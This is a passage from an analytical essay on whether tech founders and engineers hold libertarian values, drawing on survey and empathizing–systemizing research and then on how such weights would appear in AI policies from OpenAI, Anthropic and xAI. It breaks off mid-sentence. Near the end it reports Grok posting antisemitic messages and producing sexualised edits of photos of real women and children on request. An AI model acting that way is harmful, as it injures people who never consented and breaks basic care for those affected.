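The founders' opposition to regulation also has limits. Broockman and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 4, their agreement that government regulation of business does more harm than good. Founders averaged 2.61, almost the same as ordinary Democrats at 2.58. When the question mentioned the financial industry instead, founders' agreement fell by half a point, more than ordinary Democrats' did. Founders differed most from ordinary Democrats on labour, with a gap of about 50 percentage points on firing workers. Founders seem to care more about employers' freedom to run their companies than about a general principle against regulation.

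### Principle or self-interest?

An employer has obvious reasons to want weaker unions. If founders oppose regulation only because it costs them money, we can learn little from their answers about how they value liberty.

The researchers tested this by randomly asking each person one of two questions about prices. Half were asked whether it was fair for Uber to charge more when demand was high, and 93% of founders thought it was. The others were asked whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Founders have no stake in the price of flowers, but 96% considered this fair too. In the public sample, 61% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans considered it unfair.

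This is good evidence that founders really believe in market prices, but weaker evidence that they value liberty. Someone might approve of higher prices on grounds of efficiency, because they ensure that the flowers go to the people who want them most. A libertarian would add that the florist owns the flowers and may charge whatever she likes for them.

The researchers also surveyed students at Stanford University, which produces more founders of technology companies than any other American university. They expected computer science students to share the founders' views even before they had companies to protect. In the four-way choice, 57% of computer science students preferred redistribution without tight regulation, compared with 39% of biology students. PsyPost's *Tech entrepreneurs don’t fit the profile of libertarians* gives sample sizes of 158 and 150 for the two groups, which puts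 the 95% confidence interval for the difference at about 7 to 29 points.

Computer science students also resembled founders on the fairness of raising prices, but on labour unions they resembled other Democrats. Founders may therefore believe in market prices before their careers begin, while their hostility to unions may come from experience as employers or from self-interest. Stanford students may not be typical of programmers elsewhere, and some probably already imagined themselves as founders. Students in both majors were more liberal than college-educated Democrats on redistribution, social issues and globalism, so the comparison gives no evidence that computer science attracts people with the full libertarian profile.

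### The case that the industry is libertarian at heart

Many people who follow the industry will doubt these results. In 1996 Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron published a well-known critique of what they called the Californian Ideology, which Miklian and Hoelscher describe as a mixture of libertarianism, neoliberalism, individualism, countercultural beliefs and faith in technology. On this view, the libertarian part is what matters in practice, whatever founders tell researchers about taxes.

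The argument is stronger than the survey averages suggest. Founders can tell a researcher they support higher taxes without having to pay them. Their real power comes from controlling companies, which they want the government to leave alone. They can also defend that freedom effectively. When Congress considered the Stop Online Piracy Act in 2012, a bill that would have held websites responsible for pirated material on their pages, Google, Wikipedia and others urged their users to complain to their representatives. The bill soon lost its support. A reader who commented on Malhotra's article thought founders were at best "libertarians who are willing to pay their taxes", and had never seen the industry's public figures argue for higher top tax rates.

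Libertarian thought can also include redistribution. Milton Friedman, an economist whom many libertarians admire, wanted few restrictions on business but proposed a negative income tax, which would pay cash to the poor. Founders who want free markets followed by redistribution could cite him as a precedent.

The most influential investors and executives may be much more libertarian than the average founder. The 2017 survey of 603 founders gave the founder of a company with a hundred employees the same weight as the founder of a giant company. If a few people make the decisions that affect billions of users, the survey's average may be a poor guide to the values behind those decisions. The New Republic's *The Stark Political Divide Between Tech CEOs and Their Employees* argues that hostility to the state dominates among the industry's leaders, but that organized employees have turned to a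 collective politics that owes more to the socialist Eugene Debs than to Ayn Rand.

Willingness to pay taxes is a bigger exception than the joke implies, though. Universal health care and more federal spending on the poor go well beyond a basic safety net, and the founders who supported them would mostly have paid for other people's benefits. Libertarians reject a duty to do this more firmly than almost any other part of liberal politics. Someone who accepts that duty but wants to fire workers easily has a strong view about how companies should operate, and calling them a libertarian is misleading.

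The argument is stronger for a narrower claim, that the industry's leaders share libertarians' distrust of government control over business. But distrust is only one possible motive for opposing regulation. Scimex's *How Silicon Valley elites see the world* reports that a 2021 study by Hilke Brockmann and her colleagues found a "meritocratic" and "missionary" outlook among the technology elite. A founder who thinks that talented people deserve to succeed and that his company is improving the world has reason to resent regulators, even if he doesn't value liberty for its own sake.

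### Has the industry moved to the right?

The survey of founders is nearly a decade old, and several famous founders and investors have since changed political sides. In late 2023, Malhotra suspected that technology elites were becoming more conservative on issues other than regulation, but acknowledged having no survey evidence. He pointed to their opposition to Covid lockdowns, vaccine mandates, speech restrictions and the renewed emphasis on racial equity after 2020. Opposition to lockdowns and speech restrictions fits lifestyle liberty, so some of the shift he describes would make founders more libertarian as well as more right-wing.

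In 2024 Elon Musk and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz backed Trump. Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right* argued that news stories about the industry's turn to the right "exaggerate enormously", since few prominent figures supported him and some technology figures had always been on the right. But the support broadened, and the Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics* calls the shift among donors well documented. It notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Tim Cook, who run Meta, Google and Apple, appeared beside Trump at his inauguration in January 2025.

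Employees do not seem to have followed. Workers at Meta, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Apple gave overwhelmingly to Democratic candidates in 2024, according to the same article. In the Bay Area survey from that year, left-leaning developers outnumbered right-leaning ones by almost four to one. Neither source measures views on economic liberty, and donors are usually more partisan than their colleagues, but both sources make a large shift to the right among employees unlikely. Selling and Strimling had already found that the political gap between leaders and employees in technology was the fourth largest of 18 sectors, even though technology leaders were less conservative than leaders elsewhere. If leaders have moved right and employees have not, the gap is probably wider now.

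It is less clear that the founders who moved right have changed their values. Schneider argues in *Tech's Turn to Trump Was a Labor Story* that technology leaders turned right because they wanted more power over their workers, many of whom had organized protests during Trump's first term. Most founders already wanted weaker unions and easier firing in 2017, when they were voting for Democrats. They may simply care more about these issues now, especially after the Biden administration took a harder line on the industry and sued Google over its market power.

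Supporting Trump is also an ambiguous sign of libertarian values. He favours tariffs and strict limits on immigration, while 87% of the founders surveyed in 2017 supported free trade agreements. A founder who accepts those policies in return for lighter regulation of his own company accepts less economic liberty for other people so that he can have more. Donations and public appearances can't show how many founders have made that bargain, or whether they still support higher taxes on the rich, but a survey that put the 2017 questions to a new random sample could.

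## Why might technical people and libertarians resemble each other?

Engineers and libertarians could share a temperament, even if few engineers are libertarians. People who enjoy working out how things run may take up programming, and those who also respond less than others do to people's feelings may give suffering less weight when judging right and wrong. Psychologists call the drive to work out the rules of a system systemizing, and the drive to identify and respond to other people's feelings empathizing. The evidence supports only half of this explanation, because weak empathizing goes with low care scores but strong systemizing hardly does.

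### How libertarians think and feel

Iyer and colleagues measured both drives in 8,870 visitors to their website, including 637 libertarians, with 20 items for each drive. Libertarians scored lower on empathizing and higher on systemizing than either liberals or conservatives. They also reported the least sympathy (empathic concern) and the most resentment of restrictions (reactance). The table gives the effect sizes (*d*); negative numbers mean libertarians scored lower.

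| Scale | Against liberals: all | Men | Women | Against conservatives: all | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathizing | −0.76 | −0.60 | −0.65 | −0.38 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Systemizing | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Empathic concern | −0.91 | −0.81 | −0.76 | −0.44 | −0.33 | −0.42 |
| Reactance | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Among men, who make up most of the libertarians, the systemizing gap between libertarians and liberals is only 0.22, less than half the overall figure. The gaps on empathizing and empathic concern shrink much less. So libertarian men differ from liberal men mainly in how much they respond to other people's feelings, and only slightly in how much they like systems.

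Libertarians report feeling less sympathy for other people, but they don't seem to have much trouble understanding them. They scored slightly lower than liberals (−0.24) and slightly higher than conservatives (0.15) on perspective taking, the habit of imagining how things look to someone else.

Iyer and colleagues emphasize that libertarians were the only group that scored higher on systemizing (2.89) than on empathizing (2.71). But the researchers used 20 items from a list of 75 for systemizing and 20 from a list of 40 for empathizing, and a different selection could have reversed the order. Three logic puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, provide better evidence of a reasoning style. Libertarians solved more of them than liberals did, but the effect size was only 0.18 among men and 0.15 among women.

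### From temperament to politics

The researchers' model, in which temperament shapes moral values and these in turn shape the political label, has three routes:

- Empathic concern goes with higher care and fairness scores (0.61), which make the libertarian label less likely (−0.29).
- Reactance goes with higher liberty scores (0.46), which make the label more likely (0.66).
- Disgust goes with higher loyalty, authority and sanctity scores (0.29), which make the label slightly less likely (−0.10).

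Multiplying the two numbers gives the strength of each route, which is about −0.18 for empathic concern, 0.30 for reactance and −0.03 for disgust. So reactance, a dislike of being told what to do, matters most in this model, and disgust hardly matters. But among people with equal liberty scores, the more reactant ones were less likely to call themselves libertarian (−0.21), which the theory does not explain.

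A model like this can't show what causes what, because everyone answered at roughly one point in their lives. Suppose that empathic concern influences care, care influences politics, and nothing else connects them. The correlation between empathic concern and politics should equal the other two correlations multiplied together. The same is true if politics influences care, and care influences how much empathic concern people report, so the data would look identical either way. Iyer and colleagues compared three versions of their model, but in all three the influence ran towards the political label, so the comparison gives no evidence against the reverse direction.

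The model also leaves out systemizing. It describes how unsympathetic or reactant people might become libertarians, but not how people who simply like machines might do so.

### Does systemizing lower care?

Greenberg, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds*, tested how systemizing relates to moral foundations. Their larger dataset covers 7,595 people who took the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the short empathizing and systemizing scales on YourMorals.org. Some of them may also have been in the 2012 study, so this isn't a fully independent check.

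Care correlated with empathizing at 0.29 among women and 0.28 among men, but with systemizing at only −0.09 among women and −0.04 among men. Empathizing and systemizing are largely separate drives, so a person can be high on both.

The researchers ran regressions on data from 1,271 people who had also completed a longer empathy questionnaire, separating affective empathy (feeling concern for others) from cognitive empathy (working out what others think and feel). Affective empathy was by far the best predictor of care, with a standardized coefficient (beta) of 0.52 for women and 0.56 for men. If two men are equal on the other measures, the one who scores one standard deviation higher on affective empathy would typically score 0.56 standard deviations higher on care. Systemizing predicted lower care only among men, and weakly (−0.14).

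The coefficients for affective empathy are probably somewhat inflated. The empathy scale's item about tender feelings for the less fortunate closely resembles the MFQ's care item about compassion, so some of the relationship comes from measuring the same attitude twice. But this overlap isn't evidence that a love of systems weakens care.

Results for liberty are similar. Among 805 people who answered the liberty items, economic liberty correlated with empathizing at −0.28 among women and −0.22 among men. Its correlations with systemizing were only 0.08 and 0.04, too small to be statistically significant. Greenberg and colleagues nevertheless write in their summary that systemizing was positively correlated with liberty. Liberty did correlate with the difference between each person's systemizing and empathizing scores, but this difference is large for anyone who empathizes little, whether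 or not they care about systems.

That difference score helps identify libertarians. Among the 2.5% of people whose scores leaned furthest towards systemizing, 17% of the men and 10% of the women were libertarians, compared with about 7% of the whole sample. But 64% of the men in this group were liberals, so a strong preference for systems over feelings was still a poor sign of libertarian politics, at least on a website with mostly liberal visitors.

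The researchers had also predicted that systemizers would score higher on fairness, since fairness can work as a set of rules. Systemizers actually scored lower than empathizers, although the researchers state the opposite in the paper's discussion section.

### Evidence from autistic people

Simon Baron-Cohen, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, first developed the theory of empathizing and systemizing to explain autism. The paper's smaller dataset, which compares 307 autistic adults with 415 non-autistic adults, shows why some people are wrong to take the theory to mean that autistic people lack empathy.

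Autistic people scored about the same on care as non-autistic people of the same sex. They scored lower on cognitive empathy, but their affective empathy didn't differ significantly. In both groups, people with more affective empathy scored higher on care. Autistic women scored slightly higher than other women on fairness and slightly lower on loyalty and authority. Autistic men didn't differ significantly from other men on any foundation.

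These results are further evidence that systemizing doesn't reduce care. In a much larger sample, *Testing the Empathizing–Systemizing theory of sex differences* (Greenberg, Warrier and colleagues, 2018) found that autistic people scored higher than others on systemizing, with an effect size of 0.30 among men and 0.39 among women. If systemizing substantially lowered care, autistic people should have lower care scores than others, but their scores are not lower.

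The data don't support linking autism to libertarian politics or to technical jobs. In their conclusion, Greenberg and colleagues refer to autistic people's "attraction to libertarian politics", but they never asked the autistic participants about politics or liberty. In the 2018 study, autistic people were no more likely than others to work in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

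### Are technical people systemizers?

The same 2018 study has the largest sample of technical workers. More than 670,000 people, mostly in Britain, took short tests on a website for a television documentary. Among those without an autism diagnosis, STEM workers scored 1.27 points higher on systemizing (about 0.32 standard deviations) and 1.10 points lower on empathizing (about 0.23) than other people, on scales from 0 to 20. The comparison controls for sex, age, education and region, but its STEM group includes biologists and mathematicians as well as programmers.

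*Systemisers are better at maths* found a steeper pattern in a small group of 169 people classified by career. Average systemizing scores rose from 2.5 in social careers to 9.9 in biological and 17.7 in physical ones. Men averaged 13.2 and women 6.3, so differences in the share of men across fields may explain some of the increase.

The difference between science and humanities students may depend on sex. *Empathizing-systemizing cognitive styles* (Kidron, Kaganovskiy and Baron-Cohen, 2018) compared 272 science students with 147 humanities students at two colleges near New York. The effect sizes below are calculated from the paper's averages, and positive numbers mean science students scored higher.

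| | Systemizing: humanities | Science | *d* | Empathizing: humanities | Science | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.1 | 66.9 | 0.92 | 51.0 | 44.1 | −0.59 |
| Men | 64.6 | 67.5 | 0.15 | 43.5 | 39.0 | −0.38 |

Women in science were much stronger systemizers than women in the humanities, but among men the gap was small and not statistically significant. Only 31 men studied humanities, so the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The categories are also odd, since "science" included accounting and "humanities" included business. Even so, the study gives little reason to think that male programmers are much more systematic than other educated men.

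Most people in computing don't fit the stereotype of someone who prefers machines to company. McChesney, Behrend and Glosenberg (2022), in *Stereotypical descriptions of computer science career interests are not representative*, analyzed the career interests of 500 computer science workers who had taken an online survey. Only 30% had the stereotypical profile, with little interest in social or artistic work.

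The systemizing scale may exaggerate the difference between technical people and others. Aday, Schmader and Ryan (2023), in *Do Measures of Systemizing and Empathizing Reflect Perceptions of Gender Differences*, point out that its items ask about tasks such as repairing electrical wiring and checking a computer's processor speed. They argue that men may score higher because they get more chances to learn these skills. The same argument applies to occupations. A programmer may have learned to check processor speed at work, in which case the answer reflects the job more than the temperament that led to it.

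People may also misjudge their own empathy. In *Characterizing Chinese undergraduate students’ empathizing-systemizing profiles*, one group of strong systemizers reported below-average emotional empathy but was better than every other group at spotting remarks that might upset someone. Another group, whose systemizing was more technological, did as poorly as its low empathizing scores would suggest. Someone can notice an upsetting remark without caring about it, but the first group's result is a reason to treat self-reported empathy with caution.

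The figures for STEM workers allow a rough estimate of how much temperament could lower their care scores. Suppose that the whole empathizing gap of 0.23 is in affective empathy, and use the 2024 coefficients for men:

0.23 × 0.56 + 0.32 × 0.14 ≈ 0.17

STEM workers would then score about 0.17 standard deviations lower on care than other people of the same sex, age and education. Libertarian men score 1.07 lower than liberal men, so the shared temperament would produce about a sixth of that gap. This fits the survey in which IT engineers scored about the same as political moderates on care. But neither study by Greenberg and colleagues measured reactance, so technical people might still resemble libertarians in disliking restrictions.

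### Other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that both groups are mostly men. Men made up about four fifths of the libertarians in the 2012 study and of the engineers who took the MFQ, and McChesney and colleagues report a similar share among students of physics, engineering and computer science. *Measuring Empathizing and Systemizing with a Large US Sample* (Wright and Skagerberg, 2012) reports that a man picked at random will have a higher systemizing score than a woman picked at random about two thirds of the time, and that the woman will have the higher empathizing score about as often. Any two groups of mostly men will therefore look somewhat alike.

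This effect is small for care. Women in the engineering survey scored about 0.33 points per item higher than men, so a group that is 79% male should average only about 0.1 points lower than one with equal numbers of men and women. The libertarian difference on care also appears when men and women are analyzed separately.

Sex and temperament partly overlap as explanations, though. In the smaller 2024 dataset, sex didn't improve predictions of care once the researchers accounted for the difference between people's systemizing and empathizing scores. In the larger dataset, sex did improve the predictions, but less than the difference score did. Some of the gap between men and women on care may therefore come from differences in empathizing. If so, comparing men only with other men also removes part of the effect of temperament.

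Age and education can't explain the libertarians' low care scores, because the libertarians were similar to other visitors to the website in both. These factors may explain more about technology workers.

It is hard to tell whether technical work attracts people with certain values or changes people's values. Kidron and colleagues assume that students choose subjects that suit their temperament, but they tested students only once, when some had already studied their subject for years. There is better evidence that the work attracts people with certain views about markets, because Stanford's computer science students shared founders' views before they had companies themselves.

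The sociologist Erin Cech argues that engineering training teaches people to treat technical work as apolitical. Engineers who learned this might come to see other people's welfare as outside their responsibility. If training had a large effect on moral concerns in general, working engineers should score clearly lower on care than new students. The available averages don't suggest that, since American first-year engineering students averaged 3.58 per item, between the predicted scores for a man (3.42) and a woman (about 3.8) working in IT. These are different people from different surveys, so a modest decline is still possible.

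Cech's argument more plausibly explains how engineers behave at work, where they might set aside concerns they would report on a questionnaire. It doesn't explain why they would resemble libertarians in particular, because learning to keep politics out of technical decisions gives someone no special reason to oppose taxes.

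## What would a libertarian moral profile look like in an AI system's choices?

If an AI system weighed moral concerns as libertarians do, the weighting would show in what it helped with, what it refused and which warnings it added unprompted, even if it never mentioned liberty. One can make testable predictions about these choices by taking requests in which liberty conflicts with another moral concern and using the group averages from Iyer and colleagues as weights.

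### Three requests

Suppose a healthy adult asks an AI system for help planning a long fast that is legal but dangerous. Lifestyle liberty is a reason to help, and care is a reason to hold back. Libertarians' average score for lifestyle liberty is 1.74 points higher than their average score for care (4.47 versus 2.73). The gap is 0.21 points for liberals and 0.48 for conservatives.

Another adult asks for sexually explicit fiction about invented adults, which sets lifestyle liberty against sanctity. A third user asks whether rent control is just. Economic liberty suggests it isn't, because the flat belongs to the landlord. But fairness, which the MFQ mostly measures as equality, favours the tenant.

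The last two rows of the table add requests that involve loyalty and authority. One user is giving a speech abroad and wants jokes about how stupid his compatriots are. Another wants help undermining her boss's ideas in front of colleagues.

| Request | Calculation | Libertarians | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous fast | Lifestyle liberty − care | 1.74 | 0.21 | 0.48 |
| Explicit fiction | Lifestyle liberty − sanctity | 3.12 | 2.52 | 0.51 |
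| Is rent control just? | Economic liberty − fairness | 1.18 | −1.44 | 0.86 |
| Jokes about compatriots | Lifestyle liberty − loyalty | 2.22 | 1.75 | 0.39 |
| Undermining a boss | Lifestyle liberty − authority | 2.31 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Within each row, a higher number means that a system with that group's weights should lean further towards liberty. This is only an illustration, because the scales share no common unit and the liberty items may be easier to agree with. The liberals' 0.21 therefore doesn't mean that a liberal would help with the fast.

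Effect sizes share a unit, so they can be added as a rough check. Libertarians score 0.81 higher than liberals on lifestyle liberty and 1.15 lower on care, so the two groups are about 1.96 apart on the request about the fast. The next table gives this sum for each request.

| Request | Libertarians against liberals | Libertarians against conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous fast | 1.96 | 1.53 |
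| Explicit fiction | 0.83 | 2.76 |
| Is rent control just? | 3.52 | 0.44 |
| Jokes about compatriots | 0.68 | 2.24 |
| Undermining a boss | 0.75 | 2.61 |

The requests fall in the same order as with the raw scores. Rent control and the fast separate libertarians from liberals, and the other three mostly don't. On explicit fiction, almost all of the small gap comes from lifestyle liberty. A chatbot that writes erotica and mocks the flag is therefore unlikely to have a conservative profile, but it could easily have a liberal one.

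Rent control has the opposite weakness, since conservatives answer almost as libertarians do. Only the fast clearly separates libertarians from both liberals and conservatives. The best evidence would come from all three cases together. A system that readily helped with the fast and the fiction and also called rent control unjust would fit the libertarian profile. One that wrote the fiction but defended rent control and tried to talk the man out of fasting would fit the liberal profile better.

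### Telling liberty from obedience

A system that did whatever users asked would help with the fast, the fiction, the jokes and the boss without having any moral profile. To rule out simple obedience, a tester could change who bears the risk. Suppose a father wants to put his ten-year-old daughter on the same fast. Lifestyle liberty covers only choices that leave others equally free, so a libertarian system should help the man who wants to fast and refuse the father, while an obedient system would help both. A liberal system should also refuse the father, so the tester would need to measure how much the two answers differ.

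The rent control question needs a similar check. Someone might oppose rent control because it discourages building, which is an objection to its effects and has little to do with liberty. The tester could stipulate that the policy would not reduce the supply of housing in one town. An opponent who cared only about supply should then drop the objection, while someone who thinks a landlord may charge what he likes for his own flat should keep it.

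The predictions also depend on the assumption that a system with a high weight on liberty would treat an unhelpful answer as interference. That is plausible for a system that people rely on for information, but it isn't part of libertarian doctrine. Freedom from interference creates no duty to help, so a libertarian could refuse to write erotica without contradicting himself, just as a bookshop takes away nobody's freedom by not stocking it. He might even insist that the company that owns the chatbot is entitled to refuse any request.

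AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, allow a cleaner test. A man might tell the agent that manages his groceries to order no food for ten days. The agent would interfere with him if it ordered food anyway or wrote to his sister. A libertarian profile predicts that it would do neither, though it might tell him about the risks. A profile with more weight on care predicts that it would at least consider both options.

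### What OpenAI tells its models

Developers publish rules for how their AI systems should act, and these rules are easier to compare with the predictions than millions of private conversations are. The first general principle in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) is "Maximizing helpfulness and freedom for our users". OpenAI describes the assistant as a tool and says it wants to give people as much autonomy as is safe and feasible.

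OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override root rules, which mostly prohibit things such as contributing to catastrophic risks, causing direct physical harm to people or breaking the law. Below them come rules that OpenAI sets for particular products, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then instructions from users. At the bottom are guidelines that users can override just by how they talk. A request to speak like a realistic pirate, for example, overrides the guideline against swearing. OpenAI says it puts as many instructions as possible at this lowest level to avoid being paternalistic.

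OpenAI gives developers broad latitude, partly because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much "will be less competitive in an open market", a belief that could appear on a questionnaire about economic liberty.

In the example that best fits a libertarian profile, from OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan, and counts it as a violation if the model first asks the user to justify the business ethically. In the earlier table, the score for economic liberty relative to care is 1.54 for libertarians, 0.85 for conservatives and −1.36 for liberals. OpenAI's preferred answer here is therefore closer to what libertarian weights predict than to what liberal weights predict.

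But OpenAI lists the example under assuming that users mean well, and the same rule should apply to a user who wants a plan to unionize the tobacco company. If the model helped both users equally, it would be following a rule about not judging people. If it wrote the business plan without comment but warned the organizer that unions do harm, that would be evidence of a preference for economic liberty.

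OpenAI's rules fit a libertarian profile much less well where users may hurt themselves. OpenAI lists self-harm instructions among the requests that could cause harm if the model complied. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 edition of the rules extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania. It also added a root rule on respecting people's real-world ties, which discourages language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant.

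That rule is paternalistic. A lonely adult may want an AI companion that tells him he needs nobody else, and his choice doesn't limit anyone else's freedom. Because the rule is at root level, he can't switch it off. Someone who scored 1.74 points higher on lifestyle liberty than on care would presumably have made the rule a default that users could change.

The dangerous fast lies between these examples. A religious fast by a healthy man is not self-harm in the usual sense, but a model may be unable to tell it from an eating disorder. OpenAI notes that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. Even a system that gave great weight to autonomy could answer cautiously because it was uncertain about the facts. To tell whether caution came from this uncertainty or from giving autonomy little weight, a tester would have to state the man's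 health and reasons in the request and see whether the caution disappears.

OpenAI's rules on sexual content have been fairly permissive on paper since early 2025. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), which OpenAI published with the February edition, promised intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions", along with guardrails against real harm. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI reserved the strictest category, prohibited content, for sexual material involving minors, and classed erotica and gore as sensitive content, which the model could produce in appropriate contexts. In December 2025 OpenAI added limits for teenagers, including a ban on sexualised immersive roleplay, but a libertarian could accept those, since the usual argument for lifestyle liberty concerns adults.

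### The question the rules hide

The rent control request separates libertarians from liberals better than any of the others, but a model that follows its rules will reveal the least about its moral profile when answering it. OpenAI wants its models to be objective by default. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what the user wants to hear. A compliant model asked whether rent control is just should set out the main arguments and let the user decide.

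A tester would then have to look for smaller signs. The model might consistently put the landlord's property rights first, describe tenants' claims in weaker language, or write a better essay against rent control than for it. Comparing pairs of essays seems most promising, because the user has asked for a viewpoint and the model doesn't need to give a balanced answer. Even then, one essay could be better because the training text contained better essays on that side.

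OpenAI's "chain of command" determines whose instructions take priority when they conflict. It isn't evidence either that OpenAI's models value authority in the sense used in moral foundations theory. A model could follow OpenAI's rules over a user's and still help that user mock his boss, his priest and his government. OpenAI separates instruction priority from respect for authority when it generally lets a user's request for a roast override its default against abuse.

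### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI reorganized the document on 29 October 2026 around five values, which CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under human agency, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals, which resembles lifestyle liberty. Models should also support people's ability to understand and choose, which goes beyond leaving them alone and is consistent with a liberal belief in positive liberty.

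"Care" is misleading here because it need not mean the moral foundation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi gives the heading as "Act with care", which could mean acting cautiously as well as kindly. He also found that loving humanity and being curious no longer have their own sections, and he objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

This is thin evidence of a libertarian shift, even though agency moved up and love of humanity moved down. According to Infobae, OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance because a model's answers should adapt to each user's language, culture and preferences. thezvi considered the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and found no change in the red lines, OpenAI's absolute commitments against uses such as weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully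 behave as the document describes, so a change in wording may take time to affect users, or may never affect them.

### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic calls its behaviour rules for its model, Claude, a constitution. The first version, from May 2023, took principles from sources including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, and Anthropic published a new version in January 2026. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's preference for rules of action.

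The new constitution covers a case similar to the fast. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally to lean towards autonomy. This is the closest match to a libertarian prediction in either company's rules, though Anthropic also asks Claude to attend to users' long-term wellbeing. On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and, by default, not to volunteer opinions, so the rent control question is as uninformative for Claude as for OpenAI's models.

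Anthropic's September 2025 usage policy, however, prohibits sexually explicit material, which people with either liberal or libertarian moral weights would tend to allow. Someone who inferred the staff's morals from the rules alone would conclude that they were libertarian about fasting and conservative about sex. More likely, different considerations, such as the wishes of business customers, shaped different rules.

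xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has relied more on system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. In a prompt for its model Grok from late 2025, xAI told the model that it had no restrictions on adult sexual or offensive content unless other instructions set them. A prompt from July 2025 told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI removed that line after Grok posted antisemitic messages. These instructions suggest little weight on sanctity and little worry about causing offence. They would suit a libertarian, but they have no bearing on rent control or taxes, and permissiveness about irreverence is one of the things that libertarians and liberals share.

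### Erotica for verified adults

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December, as part of a principle of treating adult users like adults. He said OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which had made it less useful to people without mental health problems. After criticism, he added that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to age limits on films.

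Altman's argument is a clear statement of lifestyle liberty. He said that adults should decide for themselves about erotica, without claiming that it is good for them. But the announcement is mainly evidence against a conservative profile, because the weights for liberals (2.52) and libertarians (3.12) on explicit fiction are close. By making an exception for users in mental distress, Altman also gave some weight to care.

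OpenAI then postponed the feature, first to early 2026 while it worked on estimating users' ages. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. Checking ages is consistent with a principle that applies only to adults. An indefinite delay is harder to explain by that principle. It suggests that the company gave other considerations more weight than Altman's announcement implied, and that the announcement alone was a poor guide to the company's values.

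### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the new year of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. The results often appeared in public replies, where the women could see them.

Musk put the responsibility on users, writing that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He also accused critics of wanting an excuse for censorship. xAI at first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January X announced that it had blocked all users from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations, and the European Commission followed later that month.

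This arguably doesn't fit the libertarian profile, even though the company gave users great freedom and its owner defended it as free speech. The woman in the photograph hadn't agreed to it, and a stranger who publishes a sexualised picture of her has arguably taken a decision that was hers to make, which lifestyle liberty doesn't allow. A system with a libertarian profile would write explicit fiction about invented adults but refuse to digitally undress a real person.

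Some libertarians would dispute this. Murray Rothbard, an influential libertarian economist, denied that people own their reputations and opposed libel laws, so he might also have opposed a law against such images of adults. But that argument concerns what the state may punish, and xAI could have refused the requests without any law. Producing the images on request fits low care, or simple obedience, at least as well as it fits high liberty. The libertarian reading doesn't fit the images of children at all, because a child can't consent.

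The two cases show why "permissive about sex" is too broad a category for testing a profile. OpenAI's plan concerned adults who chose to read sexual material, while Grok's images involved people who had not consented. A test that mixed the two kinds of request would give a libertarian system and a careless one similar scores.

### Why a permissive rule doesn't reveal its authors' morals

A company might adopt a rule that favours user freedom for reasons other than a belief in liberty. It may want to attract customers who dislike lectures. Its lawyers may prefer that users make their own decisions and bear the responsibility. Its engineers may know that a model can't judge a stranger's circumstances and conclude that users should decide for themselves.

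OpenAI states some of these motives openly. One of its three goals is to maintain its "license to operate" by protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. This goal can favour giving users more freedom when they complain about refusals, or restricting them more when newspapers report what a chatbot wrote.

OpenAI also argues that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality for a vast number of people. A libertarian would like this argument, but so would a social democrat who distrusts large companies. It concerns how much power one firm should have over its users, and someone could accept it while wanting the government to regulate that firm strictly.

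Dozens of people at OpenAI have written parts of the Model Spec, and staff from research, product, policy, legal and other teams comment on it before a broad group approves the final version. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with. A permissive rule might therefore reflect what the public wants, or at least tolerates.

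The rules a company gives an AI system can be a misleading guide to its staff's moral views. Anthropic's first constitution borrowed from Apple's terms of service, but those are a commercial contract, so the borrowing reveals little about what Anthropic's staff thought was right. The constitution also drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which protects private property but proclaims rights to food, housing and medical care as well. Libertarians generally reject those rights as claims on other people.

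Some invented numbers show how weak the inference is. Suppose that one team in ten that writes behaviour rules is libertarian, that 90% of libertarian teams would adopt a rule favouring user freedom, and that 75% of other teams would adopt it too, for commercial, legal or liberal reasons. After seeing the rule, one should raise the chance that a team is libertarian only from 10% to about 12%:

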